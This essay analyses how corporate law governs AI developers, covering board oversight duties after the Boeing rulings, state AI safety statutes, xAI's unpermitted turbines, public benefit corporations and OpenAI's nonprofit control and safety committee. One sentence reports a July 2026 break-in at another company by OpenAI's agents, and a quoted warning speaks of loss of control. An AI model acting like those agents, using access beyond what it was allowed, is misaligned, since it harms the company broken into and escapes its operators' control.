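In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737 at 15,000 feet because workers had not put back four bolts. Pension funds sued 25 of Boeing's current and former directors and officers. Zurn, the judge who had let the 2021 claim proceed, dismissed their suit in August 2026. By the time of the accident, the board was discussing safety at every meeting, and its new safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The plaintiffs devoted 95 pages to material from the resulting reports and argued that nearly every update was a red flag. Zurn replied that treating the updates this way would turn good reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

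She held that a warning counts as a red flag only if it reaches the directors and suggests that the company is breaking the law or heading for a disaster. It must also resemble the harm that followed and make the need for the board to act so clear that ignoring it implies bad faith. Reports about inexperienced workers described ordinary business risk, and reports about stray debris in aircraft were unrelated to the missing bolts.

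Zurn's hardest call concerned "stamping", in which workers wrongly certified that they had completed a required step. The directors read in 2022 that managers were retraining staff and improving their tools. In 2023 they read that the rate of false stamps had held steady since 2021 and that the fixes had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn still considered this a risk that management was working on, and saw no need for the board to step in. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* reads the ruling as a retreat from the earlier cases. Most of the ruling follows settled law, but its treatment of stamping is generous to directors, because a board can apparently read for years that a fix is not working and still avoid liability if managers keep trying.

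An AI developer's board could therefore protect itself by receiving regular safety evaluations, each with a plan for reducing the dangers, even if the plans fail. Whether the models become safer is a separate matter. Boeing adopted every reform in the 2021 settlement, yet after the door-plug accident the US aviation regulator found 97 alleged instances of noncompliance. (One accident cannot show whether its aircraft were safer than they would otherwise have been.)

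In 2025, a claim survived against directors of Regions, an Alabama bank that had charged illegal overdraft fees. According to an order published by the Delaware Courts, one fact pointing to bad faith was a federal regulator's finding that Regions could have stopped charging them in 2019 but deliberately delayed. The court dismissed the claims against the officers and the directors who had joined the board later, according to a further order.

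### Business risk and the SolarWinds case

All the successful claims so far involve a company that was breaking a law or regulation. It is doubtful whether directors can be liable for ignoring a danger that no law addresses. The main case concerns SolarWinds, whose software Russian hackers had secretly altered to spy on its customers. Its full board had gone more than two years without a report on cybersecurity. In 2022 the Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity was mission-critical for such a company, but dismissed the claim because no law had required the directors to do more. The judge could imagine "an extreme hypothetical" in which ignoring a business risk would amount to bad faith, but noted that no Delaware court had imposed liability on that basis.

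The distinction between business risk and legal compliance follows from the business judgment rule, because most of a director's job is choosing which business risks to take, but directors may never choose to break the law.

Harvard University suggests that AI might supply the extreme hypothetical because some of its risks are so severe. This seems right for the worst cases. If a safety team warned that a model could help kill thousands of people and the directors refused to discuss it, a judge could easily find bad faith. Zurn's definition allows such a claim, since it covers warnings of a coming disaster as well as of illegality. But few real warnings are that stark, and the plaintiff would be asking the court to accept this kind of claim for the first time.

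### AI lawsuits and safety statutes

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Law360's *Operational AI Washing* reported much the same in June, and no such ruling appears to have followed by early December.

Stockholders have filed related suits, mainly about copyright. ABA Journal's *Big Tech companies facing new wave of lawsuits over copyright and AI* counted three against executives at Microsoft and Adobe. One, filed in June 2026 against 14 of Microsoft's directors and officers, alleges that they knowingly allowed the company to infringe copyright while developing AI, according to The D&O Diary (2026). It also alleges that the board received regular reports and approved the key decisions. The Adobe complaint, filed in April, also alleges that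 executives knew the risks, according to The D&O Diary. In November, a stockholder sued Alphabet's board in a California federal court, alleging that it ignored red flags about unlawful training on creative works, images and voiceprints, as Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports.

Chip makers face similar questions about export controls. In *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang*, a commentary written with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, Tian (2026) expects plaintiffs to ask what Nvidia's directors did about suspicions that a Singapore customer was passing chips to China. Nvidia says its own review found no evidence of this.

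All these claims rely on laws that don't specifically address AI safety. The copyright suits also share a weakness. Courts are still deciding when training on copyrighted material is legal, so directors can plead that they honestly believed it was.

Safety statutes give stockholders a stronger basis for claiming that a board failed in its oversight. Akin complained in March 2026 that patchy regulation left boards with no baseline for AI oversight, but states have begun to supply one for the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They may not make materially false statements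 about those risks. They must also let staff report dangers anonymously and share each report with officers and directors, except any it accuses, at least once a quarter.

The requirement to comply with the framework turns a company's own promise into a legal duty. Suppose a framework forbids releasing a model until certain safeguards work, and the safety team tells the directors that the safeguards do not. Directors who approved the release anyway would knowingly cause a violation. The maximum fine is only $1 million, but directors may not choose to have the company break the law and pay the fine. In the second Boeing case, Zurn set aside accounts of retaliation against whistleblowers because the plaintiffs had not shown that the board knew about them. Directors who receive the quarterly reports will struggle to claim that they did not know.

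New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), so boards will need a way to hear quickly about events such as the July 2026 break-in at another company by OpenAI's agents. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor's finding that a developer has broken the law would be a very clear red flag for its board.

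For the safety-warning test, these laws help most when the danger is catastrophic and the company's framework covers it. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that harms vulnerable users one at a time falls outside that definition, although other laws may apply. SB 53 also does not forbid releasing a model merely because it is dangerous, and New York dropped such a ban from its bill before the final version. Because a company writes its own framework, a board determined to release a model could loosen the framework first, provided that the company published the change and its reasons.

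### Duke Energy's coal ash

Directors have had to monitor compliance with detailed environmental laws for much longer. The leading case, *City of Birmingham v. Good* (2017), concerned coal ash, a toxic power-station residue that Duke Energy kept in ponds in North Carolina. In February 2014, a pipe beneath one of the ponds broke, spilling about 39,000 tons of ash into the Dan River. Duke later pleaded guilty to nine misdemeanours under the federal Clean Water Act and agreed to pay $102 million.

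Stockholders alleged that Duke's directors knew its ponds were leaking illegally and chose to put off the cost of stopping the leaks. In 2013, environmental groups announced that they would sue. The state regulator then filed its own cases, which largely blocked theirs, and proposed to settle two of its cases for about $99,000 without requiring a prompt clean-up. The stockholders claimed that the board knew Duke was colluding with a friendly regulator.

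The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the suit. The majority read the board's papers as showing that managers had told the directors about the leaks and what management was doing about them, including talking with the regulator. Even if the regulator was too lenient, leniency did not amount to corruption, and the complaint contained no specific facts suggesting that the directors knew of any illegal collusion. The directors were entitled to rely on a public authority that was dealing with the problem.

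Strine, then Chief Justice, dissented. He thought it fair to infer that Duke's strategy, with its board's support, was to run the company in a way that "purposely skirted, and in many ways consciously violated, important environmental laws". Delaying the clean-up saved money, and Duke had considerable influence in the state, whose governor had worked for the company for almost three decades. Strine concluded that the stockholders had alleged enough to continue, not that they had proved their case.

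The majority and Strine agreed that directors may not knowingly let a company pollute illegally, but disagreed about what the evidence implied. Strine's reading seems at least as plausible as the majority's, since a company that expects a token penalty has reason to welcome a lenient regulator. Under the majority's approach, weak enforcement also weakens the duty of oversight, because directors can cite a regulator's tolerance of pollution as evidence of their good faith.

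### Turbines with and without permits

The same difficulty arises with the gas turbines that power xAI's data centres around Memphis, Tennessee. In 2024, the company began using turbines without air-pollution permits at its first site, in south-west Memphis. The local health department accepted that turbines on site for less than a year did not need them. In spring 2025, thermal images taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law group, indicated that 33 of 35 turbines were running. That July, the department granted a permit for 15 of them, valid until January 2, 2027.

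Evidence about the pollution is mixed. *Time* reported in August 2025 that University of Tennessee researchers had used satellite data to estimate that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site had risen 79% since xAI arrived. Tests conducted for the city in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants measured, but they did not include ozone, which forms when nitrogen oxides react in sunlight. The area also has other industrial sources, so neither result isolates the effect of the turbines.

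xAI then installed turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, for a second data centre. State officials again treated them as temporary and exempt. In January 2026, however, the federal Environmental Protection Agency made clear in a new rule that turbines of this kind need permits even if they are portable. Mississippi approved a permit for 41 turbines in March. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sued in April under the federal Clean Air Act, alleging that xAI had been running 27 turbines there illegally.

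If Delaware law applied, the position of xAI's directors would have changed with each of these events. As long as local officials said the turbines were exempt, the directors could rely on those officials, as Duke's directors did. After the federal rule, a board that knew the turbines had no permit and kept them running to avoid losing computing power would have been more like the Regions board. Once Mississippi granted the permit, the claim against the directors would again have been weak for any turbines the permit covered. The permit allowed more turbines than the NAACP was suing over.

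In fact, xAI was a Nevada company when it made these choices. Nevada's courts hold directors personally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law, so the result would probably be similar. The NAACP's suit relies on the Clean Air Act rather than company law. The Act lets people affected by pollution sue the polluter directly, even if they own no shares.

Suppose the company in the turbine test gets every permit before switching on its one-gigawatt plant. The duty of oversight requires the board to try to make sure that someone checks the plant's emissions against the limits and reports violations. It does not require the board to ask whether those limits protect the neighbours' health. If the permit sets no limit on carbon dioxide, the directors have almost nothing to monitor for the 3.5 to 5 million tonnes the plant could emit each year. If the law requires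 the company to report its emissions, they must try to make sure it does. The emissions themselves are a business matter, and become a subject of oversight only if they threaten the company, for instance because a stricter rule is coming. Even then, a claim would probably fail under *SolarWinds*.

### Who can sue in practice

The duty matters only if someone can take a breach to court, and the first barrier is that stockholders must ask the board to sue. Under the current test, according to Mondaq, they can skip this step only if at least half of the directors gained a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct, face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lack independence from someone in either position. Most oversight suits rely on the likelihood of liability, so the plaintiffs must nearly prove bad faith before the case begins. The second Boeing suit failed because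 its plaintiffs could not do so.

Delaware has also made it harder to argue that directors lack independence. Under a 2025 amendment, courts more strongly presume that a listed company's director is independent if the board has found the director independent under stock-exchange rules. *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144* (Simmerman, Sorrels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Will was the first judge to dismiss derivative claims on that basis, in June 2026.

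Plaintiffs need internal documents to show what directors knew. Delaware lets stockholders inspect company records if they have a proper purpose, such as a credible suspicion of wrongdoing. Since 2025 the records available have been mostly formal ones, including board minutes and papers given to directors, and stockholders can rarely obtain emails. *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports that, before the second Boeing suit was dismissed, Zurn ruled that the plaintiffs must draft their complaint from such records alone and could not use the court process to demand more. A stockholder will probably not see engineers' chat messages warning managers about a model if the messages never reach the board. Staff reports that SB 53 requires a company to share with its directors should be easier to obtain.

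A stockholder must also have owned shares when the alleged wrong happened. Anthropic priced its first public share offering in November 2026, according to a headline listed by CLS Blue Sky Blog. People who first bought shares then generally cannot bring derivative suits over the company's earlier decisions.

Texas goes further with SB 29, which since May 2025 has let companies incorporated there bar derivative suits by stockholders who own less than a set share of the company, up to 3%. The law covers listed companies, and others with more than 500 shareholders that opt in, according to Sidley's *Texas Corporate Litigation Reforms Take Hold*. Southwest Airlines adopted the full 3% two days after the governor signed the law. A holder of 100 shares had already complained to the board that its directors breached their duties by abandoning a company policy, and he sued that July (DLA Piper, 2026).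 A federal court enforced the threshold against him. His complaint to the board predated the law, but the court treated the lawsuit as the relevant event, according to The Texas Lawbook.

Tesla, which develops AI for cars and robots, adopted the same 3% threshold in May 2025. At a company worth $1 trillion, a stockholder would need $30 billion of shares to sue. Few investors other than founders and the largest fund managers own that much, and those fund managers almost never bring derivative suits. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, is also a Texas company and could use the same law to shield its directors from a suit over the turbines.

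## Public benefit corporations: balancing profit against a stated purpose

Directors of a conventional company must justify any spending to lower emissions by its eventual benefit to stockholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), which is also a for-profit company, must also weigh other people's interests and a purpose named in its charter. Maryland passed the first law of this type in 2010, and Delaware's version took effect in August 2013, as Dammann recounts in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024). Anthropic has been a Delaware PBC since 2021, and OpenAI's business became one in October 2025.

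### The Delaware statute

Under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC's charter must state that the corporation is a PBC and name at least one specific public benefit. The definition of a public benefit is very broad, covering any "positive effect (or reduction of negative effects)" on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders as stockholders. The effect can be environmental, scientific or artistic, among other types. The section also describes a PBC as intended "to operate in a responsible and sustainable manner", but sets no standard for what counts as responsible or sustainable.

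Delaware originally required an existing company to get the approval of 90% of its shares to become a PBC. It reduced this threshold to two-thirds in 2015 and to an ordinary majority in 2020. A PBC can give up that status just as easily, because the board and a majority of the shares can remove the PBC provisions from the charter unless the charter requires a larger vote.

Section 365 requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, "the best interests of those materially affected by the corporation's conduct", and the named public benefit. The statute doesn't assign weights or an order of priority. If a decision would earn stockholders $50 million and cost a town $60 million, the directors may favour either.

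When directors balance these interests, they satisfy their duties if they are informed and have no conflict of interest, and if their decision is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is very lenient, because a stockholder who objects on this ground must show that no sensible person would have approved the decision. Showing that most sensible people would have decided differently is not enough.

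The same section provides that directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of their interest in the public benefit or the company's effect on them. In Dammann's example, a charter promises to support economic development in a particular city, but the city cannot sue if the board ignores the promise.

Directors get two further protections. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give them a conflict of interest when they balance profit against the stated purpose. And if they have no conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under an exculpation clause, so the clause can spare them from paying damages. Founders can make the duty stricter by reversing this second rule in the charter.

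Section 366 requires the company to give stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit and the interests of those affected, the standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success in meeting those objectives. The board chooses both the objectives and the standards. The company need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws (internal rules) require that. According to *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015), B Lab, a nonprofit that lobbied for benefit corporation laws across the country, considered Delaware's reporting rule too flexible.

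Section 367 limits who can sue over a failure to balance. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) gives June 2026 valuations of $965 billion for Anthropic and $840 billion for OpenAI. At those values, 2% of Anthropic is about $19 billion and 2% of OpenAI is about $17 billion. A listing would reduce the requirement to $2 million, which many investment funds and some individuals could meet.

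### The first ruling on PBC directors

No Delaware court ruled directly on these duties for almost thirteen years, until *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* on July 29, 2026 (Simmerman, Greecher et al., *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, 2026). The case concerned MPower Financing, a student-loan company that was short of cash in early 2025 and at risk of breaching the terms of its debts. A committee of independent directors hired advisers, looked for other offers and accepted financing from two existing lenders (Greco and Guarnera, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, 2026). The deal allowed the lenders to raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the directors had a duty under *Revlon* to get them the best price for control of the company.

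Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the suit. A duty to pursue only the highest price is incompatible with a duty to balance, so *Revlon*'s price rule does not apply to PBC directors. Cook also interpreted the "sound judgment" test as ruling out only waste, roughly giving away company assets for almost nothing. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was independent. They criticised its search for other offers but not how it had balanced the other interests.

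According to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), Cook declined to decide whether a court reviewing the sale of a PBC might ask if the directors' balancing fell outside a "range of reasonableness". That test would be stricter than waste, although Cook suggested that MPower's committee would have passed it too.

The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* wanted more for stockholders. No court appears to have held that a PBC's directors gave too little weight to the public benefit or to outsiders.

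### Turbines at a PBC

Suppose the company in the turbine test is a Delaware PBC. The people who would breathe the plant's nitrogen oxides are "materially affected" by the company's conduct, so the board must weigh their interests. It is less certain that the board must weigh the interests of people harmed by climate change. The plant's carbon dioxide would do substantial harm in total, but that harm would be spread over billions of people, many of them not yet born. The company could argue that its plant does not materially affect any one of them.

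The word "informed" probably constrains the board more than the word "balances". A conventional board could approve the turbines without asking how they would affect the neighbours, as long as it checked the law and the risks to the company. A PBC board that did this would struggle to show that its decision was informed. It would need at least a rough estimate of how much the turbines would pollute, who would be exposed, and how the cleaner alternative compares. Greco and Guarnera advise PBC boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests.

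After reading such an estimate, the board could still choose the turbines, and it might even cite the public benefit as a reason. If the charter names the development of beneficial AI, the directors can argue that getting computing power sooner serves both the company's purpose and its profits. On that argument, only the interests of those affected weigh against the turbines.

If the board never considered the pollution, a stockholder with a large enough holding could ask a court to block the project, but would be unlikely to win damages. The neighbours could not sue over the board's failure to balance their interests against profit, and would have only the claims they have against any other company.

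Naming the environment in the charter would improve their position somewhat. The climate would then count in its own right, without anyone having to identify the victims, and directors would find it harder to justify the turbines by citing the company's purpose. The biennial statement would have to include environmental objectives and facts about whether the company had met them. But the statute would still set no particular weight for the environment, and the test would be just as lenient. A board that called the turbines a temporary measure until the grid connection was ready would very likely pass it.

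An environmental purpose is easiest to honour when it matches the product. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Lemonade, Inc* (2020) contrasts two PBCs. Allbirds sold sustainable shoes and named protecting the environment as its benefit, while Lemonade sells insurance and promotes its benefit mainly by giving leftover premiums to charity. For an AI developer, an environmental purpose would often conflict with the main business, since each new data centre needs a great deal of power. Founders who wanted the environment to come first would need firmer terms in the charter, such as a ban on certain power sources or a rule that treats a failure to balance profit and purpose as disloyalty.

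The same reasoning applies to the safety warning. Users and possible victims are materially affected, so a PBC's board must inform itself about the danger to them even if the company would not be held liable. The board may delay the model and admit that stockholders will lose money as a result, which a conventional board should avoid saying. It may also decide to release the model, although OpenAI's charter adds a stricter rule for safety decisions.

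### How PBCs have fared

Chen and Mezzanotti found that founders had registered more than 6,000 PBCs in Delaware by the end of 2024. PBCs made up about 1% of the corporations formed there since 2013, and new formations have declined modestly since 2020. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026) confirmed close to 7,000 benefit corporations from public records in 13 other jurisdictions. These totals overstate the number in business. Colorado's records list more than 3,000, but only about 1,000 were in good standing in April 2026.

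Investors do not seem to avoid PBCs. Chen and Mezzanotti report that 11.2% of PBC start-ups raised venture capital within three years of founding, against 5.6% of typical Delaware start-ups. PBCs with venture backing also did at least as well when their investors sold out or the company went public. The study attributes the higher funding rate mainly to investors with social aims rather than to any advantage of the form. For example, investment in local PBCs fell in states that restricted public pension funds from considering non-financial factors. The results do not measure whether PBCs treat outsiders any better than conventional companies do, and the study notes that there is no guarantee a PBC will be run differently.

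Few PBCs have reached the stock market. Dammann found 19 that had ever been listed by the end of 2023, starting with Laureate Education in 2017. The law firm Weil counted "nearly two dozen" listed or planning to list after the *Drakes Landing* ruling. Early share prices varied. Morrison & Foerster noted that Lemonade's shares doubled on their first day in July 2020, while another PBC was trading just below its offer price that August. Nobody appears to have published a study of the returns of listed PBCs as a group, and there may be too few companies for a reliable one.

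Dammann also checked whether the 19 had committed to more than the statute requires, and compared their charters with those of 340 similar conventional companies.

| Feature | Number of the 19 listed PBCs |
|---|---|
| Charter requires more than a majority vote to drop PBC status | 4 |
| Charter gives some shares more votes than others | 9 |
| B Lab has certified the company or its operating subsidiary | 12 |
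| At least one of the three features above | 16 |
| Charter makes it easier for stockholders to sue over the public benefit | 0 |

Of the 15 companies that did not require a larger vote to give up their PBC status, 13 required one to change other parts of their charters. The PBCs' boards and their ratings for environmental, social and governance performance were much like those of the conventional companies. Dammann nevertheless thinks that stricter laws would be premature, because 16 of the 19 PBCs showed at least one meaningful sign of commitment and companies are still experimenting.

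That count is generous, because founders' extra votes protect a company's purpose only while those founders support it, and B Lab's certificate covers past performance, as Dammann acknowledges. Only the four companies that required a larger vote had made it harder for future owners to abandon the form.

### Missing reports and xAI

The best-known evidence on reporting is also discouraging. In July 2014, Murray looked for the reports of 123 benefit corporations formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia, where the law required companies to make their reports public. Murray expected to find reports for 30 to 60 of them but found reports for only 8 of the 100 that were still active. Of the 24 companies without a website, 22 did not reply to messages and the other two admitted that they had never produced a report. Excluding the 22 that did not reply raises the reporting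 rate from 8% to about 10%.

Most of these companies were presumably small and new, and at least one did not realise that the rule applied before it had any revenue. Murray believed that compliance was already rising as word of the findings spread. A large AI developer with a legal department is much less likely to overlook the rule. But an outsider could not easily repeat the count in Delaware, where PBCs only have to send their statements to stockholders.

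xAI shows how quietly a company can give up the form. It incorporated as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and promised a "material positive impact on society and the environment", according to The Decoder. It returned to the conventional form in 2024, the year it started up its Memphis turbines, though nothing shows that the two decisions were connected. In May 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was still citing xAI as an example when he explained why OpenAI wanted to become a PBC, as Chen and Mezzanotti's quotation of him shows. If a direct competitor had not noticed the change, it is unlikely that many of xAI's customers or neighbours had.

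Keeping public benefit status might not have changed much for those neighbours. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required an outsider to assess xAI's impact every year. But according to Murray, most states' reporting rules largely follow a model law that lets a company assess itself against an outside standard without an audit. The model law also lets stockholders, but not neighbours, sue to enforce the public benefit.

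### Legal cover or unaccountable discretion

Defenders of the PBC form value the freedom it gives directors to make costly choices. A PBC's board can openly choose cleaner power for the neighbours' sake and accept a lower profit, without having to present the choice as a long-term investment. This freedom matters most in a takeover. Unlike a conventional company, a PBC selling itself for cash can take a lower bid because the bidder has a better safety record. Wachtell Lipton (2026) wrote after *Drakes Landing* that a PBC's directors "can and must" balance competing interests even when they sell control.

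Critics object that the same freedom protects directors who do nothing for the public. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) reports the complaint that the form at best lets companies "green wash" ordinary profit-seeking. Judge Lori Will's argument against duties to several groups at once also applies here, since a board can justify almost any choice by citing whichever interest that choice serves. Some evidence also suggests that weaker duties to stockholders can harm a company. Chen and Mezzanotti cite a 2025 study by Bennett, Stulz and Wang, which found worse governance and lower investment among listed companies affected when Nevada loosened stockholder primacy. Chen and Mezzanotti reply that companies choose to become PBCs, so the form may still suit those whose founders and investors share its aims.

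Both sides are largely right, because the statute leaves the balancing to directors' discretion. It protects a board that wants to limit harm but requires little of one that does not. It also lets stockholders elect the board, so investors who dislike how it balances profit against purpose can replace it or vote to give up PBC status. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, argues that OpenAI's conversion to a PBC does not solve its underlying governance problem, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have each added a separate body with power over who sits on the board, a nonprofit at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic.

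## Control by a nonprofit: OpenAI

A charity called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation (PBC) that develops ChatGPT. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made it accept conditions. The most important one requires directors to disregard profit when they make safety decisions, which is stricter than the ordinary PBC duty to balance profit against other interests. The conditions also give the two attorneys general grounds to intervene, but have little bearing on how the company powers its data centres.

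### From charity to capped profit

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to the letter, the founders chose a public charity because they believed it would serve the mission best.

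OpenAI soon needed more money than donors would give, and as a charity it had no shares to sell. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the first investors. Any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit arm and owed its duties to the mission, not to investors. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

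### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the board's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to do this, and no investor could overrule them. But within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them along with Altman. Many employees stood to profit from a planned sale of their shares, which his departure put in doubt. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

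The directors had full legal control of the company, but its value lay mainly in its staff and in computing power that Microsoft supplied, and they could lose both. If the directors had refused to give in, the nonprofit might have ended up controlling very little.

The episode is a poor test of whether the board could have stopped a dangerous model. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety. But the episode suggests that dismissing the chief executive is too drastic to be a routine check. Delaying a single model would threaten employees and investors much less, so a board could do it more often.

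### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's leaders later argued that they needed a more conventional structure to raise enough capital. In December 2024 they proposed that a PBC run the business and that the nonprofit give up control and pursue separate charitable projects in fields such as health and education. Former employees and other critics asked the attorneys general to intervene, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

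The negotiations continued for several more months. In September, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, the two attorneys general told the board that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" (MLex, 2025). In October, the attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring.

*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the plan, compares the result with what came before.

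| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The management of the business | Nothing | Who joins the PBC's board, and approval of safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers above |
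| What is its financial stake? | About 2% of the equity and all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26% of the equity, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant |

The warrant entitles the nonprofit to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition considered the outcome a substantial improvement on the December plan but a large loss compared with the 2019 structure.

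### What the attorneys general obtained

California's conditions are in a memorandum of understanding that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI. Delaware's are nearly identical, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The Foundation holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. Not For Private Gain found that a two-thirds vote of the shares can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share has one vote and the Foundation opposes the removal with its 26%, holders of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to agree. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. Investors are therefore unlikely to take over the board, although they could still remove individual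 directors.

On "safety and security issues", the PBC's charter must require directors to consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest". This gives directors a single goal, which largely resolves Judge Lori Will's objection to duties owed to several groups at once. Directors can still disagree about what the mission requires. One might sincerely argue that releasing a risky model keeps OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals and so benefits humanity, and a court would find that hard to refute.

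The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board oversees the company's safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". It can demand measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC must give the committee an effective right to approve safety decisions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, may not sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings.

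Other conditions are meant to keep the arrangement open to scrutiny. The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Its senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission or any significant weakening of its special shares. The San Francisco Superior Court decides disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

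The memorandum preserves OpenAI's mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which a tax filing cannot amend. Changes to the mission's wording in the nonprofit's tax filings therefore matter less legally than they may seem. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings had changed the wording six times in nine years and that the newest version left out safety, and critics often complain that OpenAI has removed safety from its mission.

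### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation's power to appoint the PBC's directors would be a stronger check if the two boards had different members. In September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the PBC's board, so they were in effect supervising themselves. The conditions gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who did not sit on the PBC's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano on September 9. Nine of its eleven directors now serve on both boards.

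Christiano helped develop a standard method for training chatbots while working at OpenAI, which he left in 2021 to research AI safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also joined the SSC, giving it a member who has technical knowledge and has publicly warned about the risk. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, dismissed his appointment as a last-minute effort to meet the bare minimum. The appointment met only the minimum, but it came about six weeks before the deadline.

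Many directors also have business interests connected with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) counted six with such ties among the ten who served before Christiano arrived. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and two directors who joined in July 2026 run banks that are OpenAI customers. The conditions require a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but the test is weak because the PBC's board decides who qualifies, which leaves the directors judging one another.

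The Foundation itself has a financial reason to want OpenAI to grow. Its shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants that year. If the SSC delays an important model and OpenAI's value falls, the Foundation will have less to give away. The warrant strengthens this incentive because it pays out only if the share price rises tenfold in time.

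### Musk's lawsuit and the committee's record

The best evidence of how the SSC has used its power comes from *Musk v. Altman*, in which Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying the charity he helped found. The case went to trial in federal court in California in spring 2026 but has not changed OpenAI's structure. Not For Private Gain found in September that the Foundation still held its special shares and that the PBC had not amended its charter since the restructuring.

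Kolter had to testify at the trial about the committee's work, which OpenAI had kept almost entirely private. He said that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many others the committee's requests for more information before its final review had delayed a release in practice. He also said that the company had not pushed back.

This is better evidence than exists for most safety committees, because it shows the company has accepted delays. But nobody outside OpenAI knows which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or whether the company changed the models as a result. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything the company would find very hard to accept.

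Taylor's testimony was less encouraging. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he answered that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The nonprofit needs people who can check what the PBC's managers report, even if it does no research itself. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to do this. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and by September the Foundation still had no chief executive.

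### The Hugging Face break-in

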